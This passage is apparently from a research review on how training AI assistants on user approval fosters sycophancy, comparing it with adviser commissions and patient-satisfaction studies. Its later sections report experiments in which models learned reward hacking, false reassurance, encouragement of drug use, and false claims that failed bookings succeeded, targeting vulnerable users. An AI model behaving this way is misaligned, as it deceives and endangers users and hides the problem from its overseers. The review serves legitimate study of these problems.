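The audit is better evidence about how commissions would affect AI assistants than about the effects of training them on user approval. A sycophantic model would have told the index investor, correctly, that her portfolio was excellent, whereas a human adviser on commission disagrees with her because agreeing earns no commission.

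### Advisers who follow their own advice

Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, doubt the natural reading of the audit, that advisers know better and recommend expensive funds anyway. Their evidence is what advisers did with their own savings. Two Canadian firms gave them trading records that identified the advisers' personal accounts, which clients could not see. According to their 2018 draft, the sample covered 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients between 1999 and 2013.

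The advisers invested much as their clients did. They bought funds that had recently gone up, traded often, and strongly preferred active management. The funds they held charged an average of 2.43% a year, and their clients' funds charged 2.36%. After costs, both groups earned about three percentage points a year less than passive investments with similar risks would have. Advisers who chased past returns tended to have clients who did the same. When an adviser died or retired, the researchers could follow the clients to their next adviser, which helped confirm that advisers shaped their clients' choices and didn't just attract like-minded people.

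Linnainmaa and colleagues have good evidence that advisers do not hold bad funds in order to truthfully tell clients "I own this myself". Advisers kept the same habits after they left the industry and had no clients to persuade. A purely strategic adviser would also hold a portfolio no worse than his clients', but the average adviser in the study would have earned more by copying his clients. Nor do advisers seem to have picked up their views from the job, since their trading did not change systematically from before they entered the industry to when they left it.

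Conflicts of interest still affect advice. *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), an earlier draft by the same researchers, looks at funds that charge clients a penalty for selling early. Once the penalty expires, the adviser can earn a new commission, or a higher continuing one, by moving the client to another fund. Advisers did move clients at that point, usually into a fund of almost the same kind, which benefited only the adviser. The draft also compares pay and belief as explanations for return-chasing. Differences in advisers' pay explained 0.4% of the variation among clients, and adding the advisers' own habits raised the figure to 11.2%. Belief therefore mattered much more than pay, though most of the variation had other sources.

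Market selection may explain how an industry fills up with advisers who sincerely believe something costly and wrong. The Canadian advisers were franchisees whose firms checked that they were licensed and then left them to succeed or fail in the market. An adviser with more than 100 clients had a 98.9% chance of still being in business a year later, compared with 81.2% for one with five clients or fewer. If clients can't tell good advice from bad, this process keeps the advisers they like, whether or not those advisers are right. Preference training has the same weakness wherever raters can't check the answers. The sincere Canadian adviser is therefore a better comparison for a sycophantic model than the Boston broker who argues against index funds.

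The two accounts call for different remedies. A ban on commissions would have stopped the trades made after penalties expired, but it would have done little about an adviser who puts his own pension into the same funds. Linnainmaa and colleagues do not extend their result to every adviser. Firms elsewhere may hire advisers who believe in their own advice because sincerity helps them sell, in which case the conflict of interest is the firm's.

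### Peace of mind as the thing people buy

Rossi and Utkus surveyed investors about what they want from a financial adviser. According to D'Acunto and Rossi's summary, people hire advisers largely for reasons other than maximising returns, such as peace of mind, access to an expert's opinion and handing over decisions. Most also did not know how much they paid.

The most detailed recent figures come from the investment company Vanguard. *The emotional and time value of advice* (Costa, Martino and de la Fuente, 2025) reports a July 2024 survey of 12,443 Vanguard investors, 7,746 of whom also paid the company for advice. Among the advised clients, 86% said they had more peace of mind than they would managing their finances alone, 12% said advice made no difference, and 2% said they had less. High financial stress (a score of 8 or more out of 10) affected 14% of advised clients and 27% of those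 who invested for themselves.

Vanguard sells the advice, so it has an interest in these numbers. The sample leaves out anyone who tried the service, disliked it and left. The main question required clients to imagine how they would feel without an adviser, and people who pay for something each year have a reason to think it helps. Costa and colleagues themselves point out that advised clients differ from unadvised ones in wealth and age, which complicates the comparison of stress levels, since richer people worry less about money whoever manages it. People may also sign up because they are already anxious, which would bias the comparison the other way.

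Even after a generous discount for all this, it is hard to believe that the 86% is mostly an illusion. The responses from clients of Vanguard's digital service are more surprising. Of 920 such clients, 69% reported more peace of mind, compared with 88% of those with a human adviser. Negative feelings about money, such as worry and being overwhelmed, had eased since joining for 57% of digital clients, compared with 79% of those with a human adviser. The automated service manages a portfolio and doesn't discuss customers' fears, so these figures can't be applied directly to chatbots, but they make it less likely that only a person can calm people about money.

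When asked why they had first signed up, 74% of advised clients named peace of mind and 87% named help with choosing and monitoring investments, so most apparently expected both. The defence that clients knowingly give up returns in exchange for calm doesn't apply to those who thought they were also getting better investments.

### Satisfied patients

In medicine, the most cited evidence against pleasing people is *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012). The study used a US government survey that followed 51,946 adults for two years each between 2000 and 2007. In the first year, patients rated their care overall and reported how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them. The researchers then compared the most and least satisfied quarters in the second year, and checked death records for 36,428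 participants up to the end of 2006.

Compared with the least satisfied patients, the most satisfied were slightly less likely to visit an emergency department, but their odds of a hospital admission were 12% higher. They spent 8.8% more on health care overall and 9.1% more on prescription drugs. Their death rate was also 26% higher, with a margin of error from 5% to 53%. These figures are adjusted for age, income, insurance, chronic illness, self-rated health and earlier spending.

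Patients who were closer to death may have seen their doctors more, received more attention and appreciated it. This seems a more plausible explanation for the difference in death rates than agreeable doctors granting requests for tests and drugs that end up killing people, because an extra 9% of spending would have to be extraordinarily dangerous to raise the death rate by a quarter. Fenton and colleagues tried to rule out the effect of existing illness by dropping patients in poor health or with three or more chronic diseases, and the difference in death rates grew to 44%. That result weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because researchers can adjust only for illness that the survey records, and a doctor may notice a patient's decline well before it leads to another diagnosis.

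Xu, Buta and colleagues (2015) tested the explanation more directly in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient-Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*. Using the same survey, they separated deaths that medical care could have prevented from deaths that it couldn't. If over-treatment or neglect explained the link between satisfaction and death, the link should have been clearest among the preventable deaths. They found a significant link only among the deaths that care could not have prevented. Of the five satisfaction questions, only the one about whether doctors spent enough time with patients predicted death on its own, as one would expect if doctors spend longer with very sick people. More than half of the patients also moved to a different satisfaction quartile within a year, so a single year's answers are a poor guide to the kind of doctor someone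 has.

By contrast, studies that compare hospitals have found better care where patients are more satisfied. Glickman and colleagues (2010) studied 6,467 heart attack patients in 25 US hospitals. Hospitals with more satisfied patients followed treatment guidelines more closely, and fewer of their patients died. In *Patient Satisfaction and Quality of Surgical Care in US Hospitals*, Tsai, Orav and Jha (2015) compared nearly 3,000 hospitals that performed major operations. Death rates were 3.1% in the quarter of hospitals with the most satisfied patients and 3.6% in the quarter with the least satisfied. Readmission rates were also lower in the hospitals with the most satisfied patients.

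Neither these results nor Fenton's show that satisfaction itself affects mortality. A well-staffed hospital will tend to have both happier patients and fewer deaths, and patients who die on the ward don't fill in the questionnaire. But the hospital studies are evidence that pleasing patients doesn't always conflict with treating them well. Patients can see whether a nurse comes when they ring, which matters for their recovery, but they are much less able to judge whether they needed a drug.

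### Prescriptions and five-star ratings

Antibiotics provide a cleaner test because they don't work against the viruses that cause most coughs and colds. Martinez, Rood and colleagues (2018) studied 8,437 video or phone consultations for respiratory infections on an American telemedicine service, where patients rated the doctor out of five stars. Doctors prescribed an antibiotic in 66% of the consultations. Of the patients who got one, 90.9% gave five stars, compared with 72.5% of those who got no prescription at all.

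The remaining patients were prescribed something other than an antibiotic, and 86.0% of them gave five stars. Most of the difference in ratings therefore came from getting a prescription at all, rather than from getting an antibiotic. A doctor who withholds an unnecessary antibiotic could avoid much of the drop in ratings by prescribing a cough medicine or nasal spray instead. The study doesn't establish which antibiotics were unnecessary, but since 66% of patients received one, a great many must have been. Sicker patients may also have been both more likely to receive antibiotics and more grateful for treatment.

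The effect looks smaller across a whole health system. Ashworth, White and colleagues (2016) matched prescribing records with patient surveys for 7,800 general practices in England, nearly all of them. Practices that prescribed more antibiotics had more satisfied patients, and antibiotic prescribing was the strongest predictor of overall satisfaction among 13 prescribing measures. But the researchers estimated that a practice prescribing 25% fewer antibiotics would score only 0.5 to 1 percentage points lower. Because practices' scores are close together, that difference would still lower its position by three to six places in a ranking of a hundred. A doctor judged on rank would therefore feel pressure to prescribe antibiotics, even though patients' satisfaction would differ very little.

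Evidence on opioids is more mixed. Sites, Harrison and colleagues (2018) examined 19,566 US adults with conditions such as back pain and arthritis. Those who took prescription opioids had about 32% higher odds of being highly satisfied with their care than those who took none, and the odds were higher still for people who took more. Schwartz and colleagues (2014) studied 4,749 emergency patients and found no link between satisfaction scores and whether patients had received painkillers, including opioids. The two results may not conflict, because long-term users have usually settled with a doctor willing to prescribe, while emergency patients see whoever is on duty. Neither study supports a confident claim that satisfaction surveys drove opioid prescribing.

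A randomised experiment shows that patients' wishes change what doctors do, which these correlations between ratings and prescriptions can't show. Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues (2005) sent actors on 298 unannounced visits to 152 doctors, in a medical counterpart of the adviser audit. Some of the actors described a passing low mood after a setback, for which drugs are of little help. Doctors prescribed these actors an antidepressant in 10% of visits where they didn't mention medication, 39% where they asked whether medicine might help, and 55% where they named a brand they had seen advertised.

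The same willingness to oblige helped when other actors described serious depression. Only 31% of those who made no request got an antidepressant, compared with 76% of those who made a general request. Going along with a patient's request can therefore do good or harm, depending on whether the treatment is appropriate. The experiment doesn't show why the doctors agreed. They may have wanted to please the patient or save time, or they may have taken the request as a sign of how bad the patient felt.

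### Whether a clear test result reassures anyone

Doctors often order a scan or a blood test that they expect to come back normal, because they think the result will put the patient's mind at rest. Rolfe and Burton (2013) tested whether it does in *Reassurance After Diagnostic Testing With a Low Pretest Probability of Serious Disease*. They combined 14 randomised trials with a total of 3,828 patients, whose complaints included indigestion, back pain, headaches and palpitations. In each trial some patients had a test straight away and others did not.

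Patients who had the tests were about as worried about their illness afterwards as patients who hadn't, and about as anxious in general. Their symptoms were just as likely to persist. They did make somewhat fewer later visits to their doctor, with odds about 23% lower. Only a few of the trials measured worry directly, and those may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

Howard and colleagues (2005) ran a trial with 150 patients who had chronic daily headache and offered brain scans to some of them. Three months later, the patients offered scans were less worried than the others that something serious was wrong. The difference had disappeared after a year, so a survey taken only at three months would have missed that the reassurance did not last.

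The untested patients still saw a doctor, who presumably explained why a serious cause was unlikely. Rolfe and Burton therefore found that a test adds little reassurance to an ordinary consultation, but their result doesn't show how much the consultation itself reassures patients. It also concerns people whose symptoms keep coming back. Each new headache can revive the fear, whatever last year's scan showed. Someone who checks a falling share price every morning may similarly start worrying again after being reassured.

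### Is paying for peace of mind a mistake?

Paying a broker for reassurance need not be a mistake. People buy insurance they expect to lose money on, and this isn't usually considered foolish. The Oregon broker clients also knew the basics of finance, with 90% answering four simple questions correctly in a follow-up survey, nearly the same share as among those who chose their own funds. If a saver knows that her broker costs her around $1,000 a year and would rather pay that than worry about her savings, an economist has no grounds to overrule her.

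Few clients seem to have knowingly chosen to pay for calm. Most of those whom Rossi and Utkus surveyed didn't know what they were paying, so they can't have decided that it was worth the price. Many could also have had the calm for less. When Oregon stopped offering brokers, nearly half of the employees most likely to want one moved into a fund that made the decisions for them. Those employees may have lost some comfort, which Chalmers and Reuter didn't measure, but they had been paying a very high price for it.

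Paying for reassurance is harder to defend in two medical cases. An antibiotic prescribed for a cold breeds resistant bacteria that other people will catch, so the patient's satisfaction isn't the only thing at stake. A scan that relieves worry for three months is poor value for money, even judged only by the reassurance it provides.

An AI assistant can offer much the same comfort as a human adviser for a small subscription or for free, which removes the fees that explain almost half of the Oregon shortfall. Users still bear the cost of acting on bad advice, which account statements don't list.

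## Whether satisfaction ratings track the quality of advice

Developers who train an assistant on user approval know how users rated its answers but seldom learn what happened to those users afterwards. This would matter little if people reliably rated better advice more highly. Researchers can't easily tell from ordinary records whether people do this, because clients choose their own advisers and mostly hear what already suits them. The most useful studies are therefore those in which experimenters chose the advice and knew which of it was good.

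### Advice people disagree with

Schoar and Sun ran their trial at MIT and Harvard in 2012 and published the latest version of their analysis in December 2025. About 500 people from the Boston area first ranked seven elements of an investment strategy by importance and answered eight questions about finance. The rankings showed whether they leaned towards low fees and diversification, which index funds offer, or picking stocks and timing the market. Each person then watched a video of four to six minutes in which an actor played a financial adviser, using one of two scripts that real advisers had helped to word. One script recommended cheap index funds, and the other recommended funds whose managers look for promising companies and sectors. The researchers assigned the videos at random, so about half the participants heard advice that contradicted their own view.

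Most academic research favours index funds for ordinary investors, so the video recommending them gave better advice than the one recommending stock-picking. Participants rated their agreement with the recommendation from 1 to 9. On average, they rated advice 0.64 points lower when it contradicted their existing view, and rated the index-fund video 0.64 points higher than the stock-picking one. The quality of the advice and its fit with their view therefore affected ratings about equally. The two effects added together for people who were already right, but cancelled out for people who were wrong, so they rated the two videos about the same.

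Splitting the participants by financial knowledge makes this clearer. The table shows how many points higher each group rated the index-fund video than the stock-picking video:

| | Already leaned towards index funds | Already leaned towards stock-picking |
|---|---|---|
| Six or more questions right | +2.0 | −0.2 |
| Five or fewer right | +0.6 | +0.1 |

Knowledgeable participants marked advice that contradicted their view down by 1.20 points. The others marked it down by only 0.21, which could be chance. Most of the knowledgeable group's penalty came from people who correctly preferred index funds and disliked being told to pick stocks. Those in the group with the mistaken view rated the two videos almost the same, so closed-mindedness probably doesn't explain the penalty. This group's ratings were informative only when the raters were already right about the point in dispute.

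Asking people how far they agree with advice is an odd way to measure satisfaction, since they will naturally agree less with advice that contradicts their views. Schoar and Sun got similar results when they asked how convincing the advice was. They also asked whether participants would return to the adviser with their own money, which is closer to what a business cares about. The differences in those answers were smaller and mostly within the range of chance. Even participants who favoured index funds were no keener to return to an adviser who recommended index funds. Participants found the advisers equally likable whatever they recommended, so a cold manner doesn't explain the lower ratings.

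Some participants also heard how the adviser was paid. They rated the same advice 0.55 points higher when the adviser charged a flat fee than when the adviser earned commission, and the difference was clearest among those who knew little finance. Considering how an adviser is paid is a sensible way to judge advice one can't assess directly. But it would not reveal a bias that an AI assistant had picked up from training on approval, because there would be no commission to notice.

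### Low marks for advice that works

People can follow advice even when they rate it no higher than the opposing advice. At the end of the session, participants chose one of six portfolios, knowing they might win $3,000 invested in it. Among those who had leaned towards stock-picking, 81% chose an index fund after the index-fund video, compared with 25% after the stock-picking video. Their beliefs also differed by 3.1 points on a scale from −4 to +4, but their ratings of the two videos differed by only 0.02 points.

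A reward model trained on these ratings and given only the advice would learn to favour index funds, which got higher marks overall. But people who consult a chatbot often reveal what they already think, as the saver did when she said she should probably hold on. A reward model that also used this information would learn to favour index funds for people who already wanted them. For people who needed persuading, it would score the correction and the mistaken advice about equally. Training could then remove the correction if it had any small disadvantage, such as being longer or less cheerful, even though it was the advice that changed people's minds.

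Advice that changes people's minds is not necessarily good either. Among people who had leaned towards index funds, 94% chose one after the index-fund video but only 49% did after the stock-picking video, which they had rated lower. Those with less financial knowledge moved 2.3 points towards stock-picking, compared with 0.85 for the more knowledgeable. Rewarding an AI adviser for persuasion instead of approval would therefore also reinforce bad advice. Schoar and Sun matched each index portfolio with an actively managed one of similar risk and return after fees, so people's choices indicate what they had come to believe but not how much they would earn.

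More than 80% of participants had a college degree, and every participant watched a recording. People who can argue with an adviser, or who have known one for years, might react differently.

### A cheerful adviser and a careful one

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) tested conversations with a chatbot in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* They recruited 64 people at a university and divided them between two studies. In the personality study, 31 participants gave usable data. Each consulted two versions of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, one instructed to behave like an extrovert and the other to be conscientious and reserved.

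Participants read a short description of an invented investor, such as a cautious person who wants regular dividends, and played that person in a conversation with the chatbot. The chatbot asked about their preferences and discussed four stocks, which they then ranked. The researchers calculated the correlation between each ranking and one based on a financial expert's scores for that investor, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

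| | Extroverted version | Conscientious version |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the expert's ranking | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Willingness to use the adviser (1–7) | 5.46 | 4.89 |
| Overall satisfaction (1–7) | 5.58 | 5.27 |
| Emotional trust (1–7) | 5.15 | 5.04 |

Participants were more willing to use the extroverted version again, and this difference is fairly well supported, but the difference in satisfaction could easily be chance. Emotional trust differed clearly only among participants whose preferences both versions had recorded reasonably well (5.24 against 4.71). The extroverted version used more positive words and fewer negative or uncertain ones. The researchers read the conversations and found that it also tended to skip serious drawbacks, which is close to unjustified reassurance.

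The evidence that the cheerful version led to worse decisions is much weaker. Takayanagi and colleagues give no significance test for that comparison, and ranking only four stocks is a very coarse measure. By a rough calculation, a gap this large would appear about one time in three even if everyone had ranked the stocks at random. The study is therefore stronger evidence that people like a cheerful adviser than that they prefer one that leads them to worse decisions.

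The second study, with 29 usable participants, compared a version that had the investor's preferences in its instructions with one that didn't. The correlation with the expert's ranking was 0.31 with the preferences and 0.11 without. It rose to 0.48 when the chatbot had recorded most of the preferences correctly and fell to −0.23 when it hadn't, which suggests that wrong preferences steered people towards unsuitable stocks. But participants rated the two versions almost equally for understanding their needs (5.72 and 5.76 respectively). They did notice that the personalised version supplied more of the financial knowledge they needed. It seems they could judge how much information they got, but not whether it suited the investor. That may be partly because the investor was someone else, and people with their own savings at stake might notice more.

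### Accurate and inaccurate medical answers

Medical advice allows a more direct comparison because doctors can grade each answer. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-3 answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply to patients. Four doctors graded the model's answers, 56% of which met the researchers' standard for high accuracy. The researchers then selected 30 accurate AI answers, 30 inaccurate ones and 30 written by doctors. In the main experiment, 96 members of the public each rated ten answers without knowing whether a doctor or the model had written them.

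| | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trust (1–5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Completeness and satisfaction (1–5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Understood the answer (1–5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Participants rated accurate AI answers slightly higher than inaccurate ones on every measure, so their ratings may contain a little information about accuracy. For validity, trust and satisfaction, the only statistically reliable gap that Shekar and colleagues report is between the accurate AI answers and the doctors' answers. Participants also found the AI answers much easier to understand than the doctors', and readers can judge clarity for themselves in a way they can't judge accuracy. Some of the doctors had plainly typed in a hurry,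 and one reply about taping fingers had several misspellings.

If 56% of answers are accurate, as in the original set, the percentages in the table imply that an answer has a 58% chance of being accurate when a reader calls it valid and about a 33% chance when a reader calls it invalid. A verdict of "invalid" is therefore more informative, but readers would give it to fewer than one answer in ten. With thousands of ratings, a developer could detect even a small preference for accuracy, though training would also reinforce clear writing, which readers prefer more strongly.

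The comparison has weaknesses. An answer counted as inaccurate even if three of the four doctors had marked it "maybe" and the fourth "yes", so some of those answers were not badly wrong. The graders also knew that a model had written them. Six other doctors who graded AI and human answers without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy, whereas doctors who knew the source marked the AI answers lower, so professional raters can be swayed too. The participants were only imagining themselves as patients, and newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3. The AI answers were also no more positive in tone than the doctors' answers, so the experiment shows how poorly people detect errors but not whether they rate reassuring answers more highly.

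### Conversations that weaken people's judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied what users of Claude approve of. The four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, replace their values with the assistant's, or lead them to act against their own values. According to Anthropic's summary, about one conversation in 1,300 carried a severe risk of false beliefs, and about one in 6,000 carried a severe risk of misguided action. The classifier flagged about 5.6% of conversations on health and wellness, 1.2% of those on business and finance, and under 1% of those on education and careers.

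The researchers measured approval using 563,612 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Overall, 79.8% of these clicks were positive. The share was higher in conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms. It was well below average where users seemed to have acted against their own values, or adopted values that weren't theirs, because of the assistant. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it.

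The evidence does not establish that people like such advice until they try it. The researchers compared different conversations rather than asking the same users twice. The classifier was also instructed to look for signs of regret when deciding whether to count an action as harmful. People who regret following advice tend to rate it badly, and users who acted on similar advice and were content would have been left out of the harmful group.

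The results for false beliefs don't have this problem and are more troubling. Users who had adopted a false belief during a conversation, and in some cases acted on it, still gave more positive ratings than average. Most showed no sign of having discovered the mistake, so asking them to rate the conversation again later would probably have changed little.

A high rating for a flagged conversation isn't always a sign of bad advice. In one invented example, a tired user who hasn't eaten and has a report due asks the assistant to decide what to do next. The researchers' grader flagged a reply that tells the user to eat, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. It preferred a reply that also recommends eating first but leaves the decision to the user. Many people would reasonably prefer the flagged reply. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their grader is noisy and that they don't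 know how users would have rated a different answer. Some of the extra approval for flagged conversations may therefore reflect a liking for direct answers.

Developers also do not have to train models directly on raw user approval. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test conversations designed to tempt a model into weakening the user's judgement. They generated 32 answers to each and picked the best using one of Anthropic's reward models, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. This neither raised nor lowered the share of objectionable answers by much, although the thumbs-up data might have suggested an increase.

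### When a rating is informative

Ratings are most useful when users see the result quickly, as when someone sends a drafted message and gets a furious reply within the hour. Users can also judge an answer well if they can check it, for example by comparing a suggested salary with advertised pay or a dose with the leaflet in the packet. They may not need an outside check to notice defects that are visible in the answer itself, such as flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants gave the more flattering chatbot lower ratings. A missing drawback is harder to notice because users have to know about it already.

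Ratings from informed users are a less promising solution than they seem, because the people whose ratings best separated good advice from bad in the investment trial already knew the answer and needed the advice least. A developer can hire experts to rate answers instead, as long as they know the particular subject, not just the general field, and don't know which answers a model wrote. But experts who see only the conversation still can't tell how things will turn out for the person asking.

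Developers should give user ratings little weight when users cannot check the answer and will not see the result soon. Complaints still deserve more attention than praise in these cases. If a saver clicks thumbs-down because the advice did not account for her earlier statement that she needs the money in eighteen months, she has pointed out a real error.

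## What training on user approval does to a model

In Schoar and Sun's trial, people who leaned towards stock-picking rated the correction and the mistaken advice about equally. Even a preference this weak among raters can become a strong tendency in a model, because preference training pushes the model towards whichever answer scores higher rather than reproducing raters' preferences in proportion.

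### From a slight lean to a strong habit

Raters usually compare two answers, A and B, to the same question. The developer fits a reward model that gives each answer a score, r, so that the chance of a rater preferring A to B is

1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

Only the gap between the scores matters. If the scores are equal, raters split evenly. If A scores 0.3 higher, they prefer it about 57% of the time, and if it scores 3 higher, about 95%.

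The developer then trains the assistant to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. If training balanced these two aims perfectly, it would multiply the odds of the assistant giving A rather than B by

exp((rA − rB)/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. The smaller β is, the further the model may move.

Suppose savers with falling shares ask an assistant whether to hold on, and it gives 20% the soothing answer and 80% the accurate one. Raters prefer the soothing answer by 57 to 43, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.3. If β, the weight on the penalty for departing from the original model, is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a soothing answer by exp(0.3/0.1), or about 20. The odds rise from 1:4 to 5:1, so the assistant gives the soothing answer to about 83% of savers, although raters preferred the accurate one 43% of the time. If β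 were 1, the share would rise only to 25%.

### When training makes a model more agreeable

The same arithmetic works in the other direction when raters prefer the accurate answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that training increases agreement with a user's false belief exactly when the average of exp(r/β) over the answers the original model might give is higher for those that agree with the belief than for those that correct it. The paper's own β is the inverse of the one used here. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training.

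Because exponentials grow quickly, hard training makes that average depend mostly on the few best-scoring answers. A handful of very popular flattering replies can then outweigh a large number of decent corrections. The result also depends on how often the model endorsed a mistake before training. A model that endorsed a particular mistake once in 10,000 answers would still endorse it only once in 500 after the twentyfold increase in the example.

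Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made the selected answers more sycophantic on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others.

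It might seem that training would do more good than harm if raters favour accuracy on most questions, but this depends on how hard the developer trains. Suppose the gap is 0.3 in favour of reassurance on 35% of questions and 0.3 in favour of accuracy on the rest, and the model starts by reassuring 20% of users on both kinds:

| Penalty, β | Share reassured where raters favour reassurance | Share reassured where raters favour accuracy | Share reassured overall |
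|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 25% | 16% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 8% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 83% | 1% | 30% |
| 0.05 | 99% | under 0.1% | 35% |

Gentle training slightly lowers the overall share of users the model reassures, but harder training raises it. Because the share starts at 20%, it can fall by at most 20 points on the questions where raters favour accuracy, but it can rise by up to 80 on the others. A model that began by reassuring half of its users would improve instead, with the share falling to about 36% when β is 0.1.

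Real training differs from the formula in ways that usually weaken the effect. The effect depends on the gap in total reward, so a correctness signal that favoured the accurate answer by 0.3 would cancel the raters' preference. Developers also have limited computing power and can stop training early. A model can't adjust its answer to each question separately, because the same parameters produce all of its answers. But imperfect training can make matters worse if the reward model overrates some kind of answer and the assistant learns to produce it. A correctness signal is also hard to build for the saver's question, because nobody can look up whether she should hold.

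Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but didn't test, that models become more sycophantic when the person who asked the question rates the answer, because that person shares any mistake in the question. If they are right, users' clicks are a riskier signal than ratings from hired strangers, since the person clicking is nearly always the person who asked.

### What raters' choices reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied what raters reward in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They labelled answers in one of Anthropic's preference datasets by features such as truthfulness, then used a statistical model to predict which answers people had chosen. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices that had not been used to fit it, roughly matching a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the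 best predictors that an answer would be chosen. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen, other things being equal, so a model trained on the data could learn both preferences.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) also studied that dataset, HH-RLHF, and two others. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people who try models on a public website, and Community Alignment collects the choices of annotators in five countries. The researchers used an AI grader to judge how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The grader matched human judgements in about 92% of test cases.

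| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The 57:43 split in the example is therefore realistic for a general preference for agreement. Much of this preference is harmless, though, because users are often right. In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable answer led by 14.5 percentage points when the user had made a valid factual claim.

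When the user made an invalid claim about morals or other people, raters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but favored the less agreeable one by 2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters typed their own questions, so this ordering fits the conjecture that people favor agreement more when they rate answers to themselves, but the datasets also differ in many other ways.

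In Kőszegi's model, a kind doctor shades the truth less when mistakes are more serious. An AI trained on ratings could behave like that only if raters became stricter as the stakes rose. They did in HH-RLHF, where the lead of agreeable answers fell from 12.5 points on low-stakes claims to 2.9 on high-stakes ones, but in Chatbot Arena the lead rose from 7.8 to 16.3. A developer therefore can't count on raters to penalise reassurance where it is most dangerous.

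### Training on hearts

To test directly whether training on approval changes a model, researchers need several versions of the same model, each trained with a different weight on approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test with users of Meta's chatbot, who could press and hold a response to give it a heart (a "Love" reaction). About one response in a thousand received a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million responses, 10% of them with hearts, to predict whether a response would get one.

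They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, but the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly chosen users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts received | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
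| Unsafe answers to adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to only 28 extra hearts per 100,000 responses, but the training changed the model's replies to everyone, including the great majority of users who never give a heart. The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, though their length hardly changed. The model also began saying goodbye to people who weren't ending the conversation, because users often give a heart when a pleasant conversation ends. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the model raises its score without doing what the developer wanted the score to measure.

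Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This matters for advice because a saver may forget to mention when she needs her money, and the assistant can find out only by asking. In one published comparison, a user is having a bad day, and the baseline model offers support and asks what is on the user's mind. The response that scored higher for hearts leaves out the question and adds that "tough times are temporary, and things can improve". The user hasn't yet said what is wrong, so there are no grounds for the reassurance.

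Han and colleagues didn't measure how often the models gave false comfort, and the helpfulness score came from another reward model, not from what happened to users. They found that their heart-predicting model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual responses, and concluded that it was useful only for tone and style. The experiment is good evidence that training on approval makes a model more soothing, but weaker evidence that it makes the model less accurate.

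### Users who reward bad advice

An earlier experiment tested what happens when some users reliably reward harmful answers. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users, because using real people would have been unethical and expensive. In each round of training, the model held conversations, the simulated users rated them, and the researchers updated the model to favour whatever had earned a thumbs-up.

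The researchers built four settings in which simulated users asked for support with a destructive urge, asked whether to try something harmful, discussed politics, or asked for help with a booking that then failed. The researchers had instructed these users to reward bad answers, and the model learned to give such answers within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use, left out the drawbacks of risky choices, endorsed extreme political views and claimed that failed bookings had gone through.

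Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only a few users reward encouragement of their urges. Even when just 2% of users did so, the model learned to encourage those users' urges while giving everyone else proper advice. It identified them from cues in the conversation, such as signs of dependence on the chatbot. A developer who looked only at average behaviour would have seen almost nothing wrong, and the trained models often scored about the same as before training on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way, because the model usually has no information about them.

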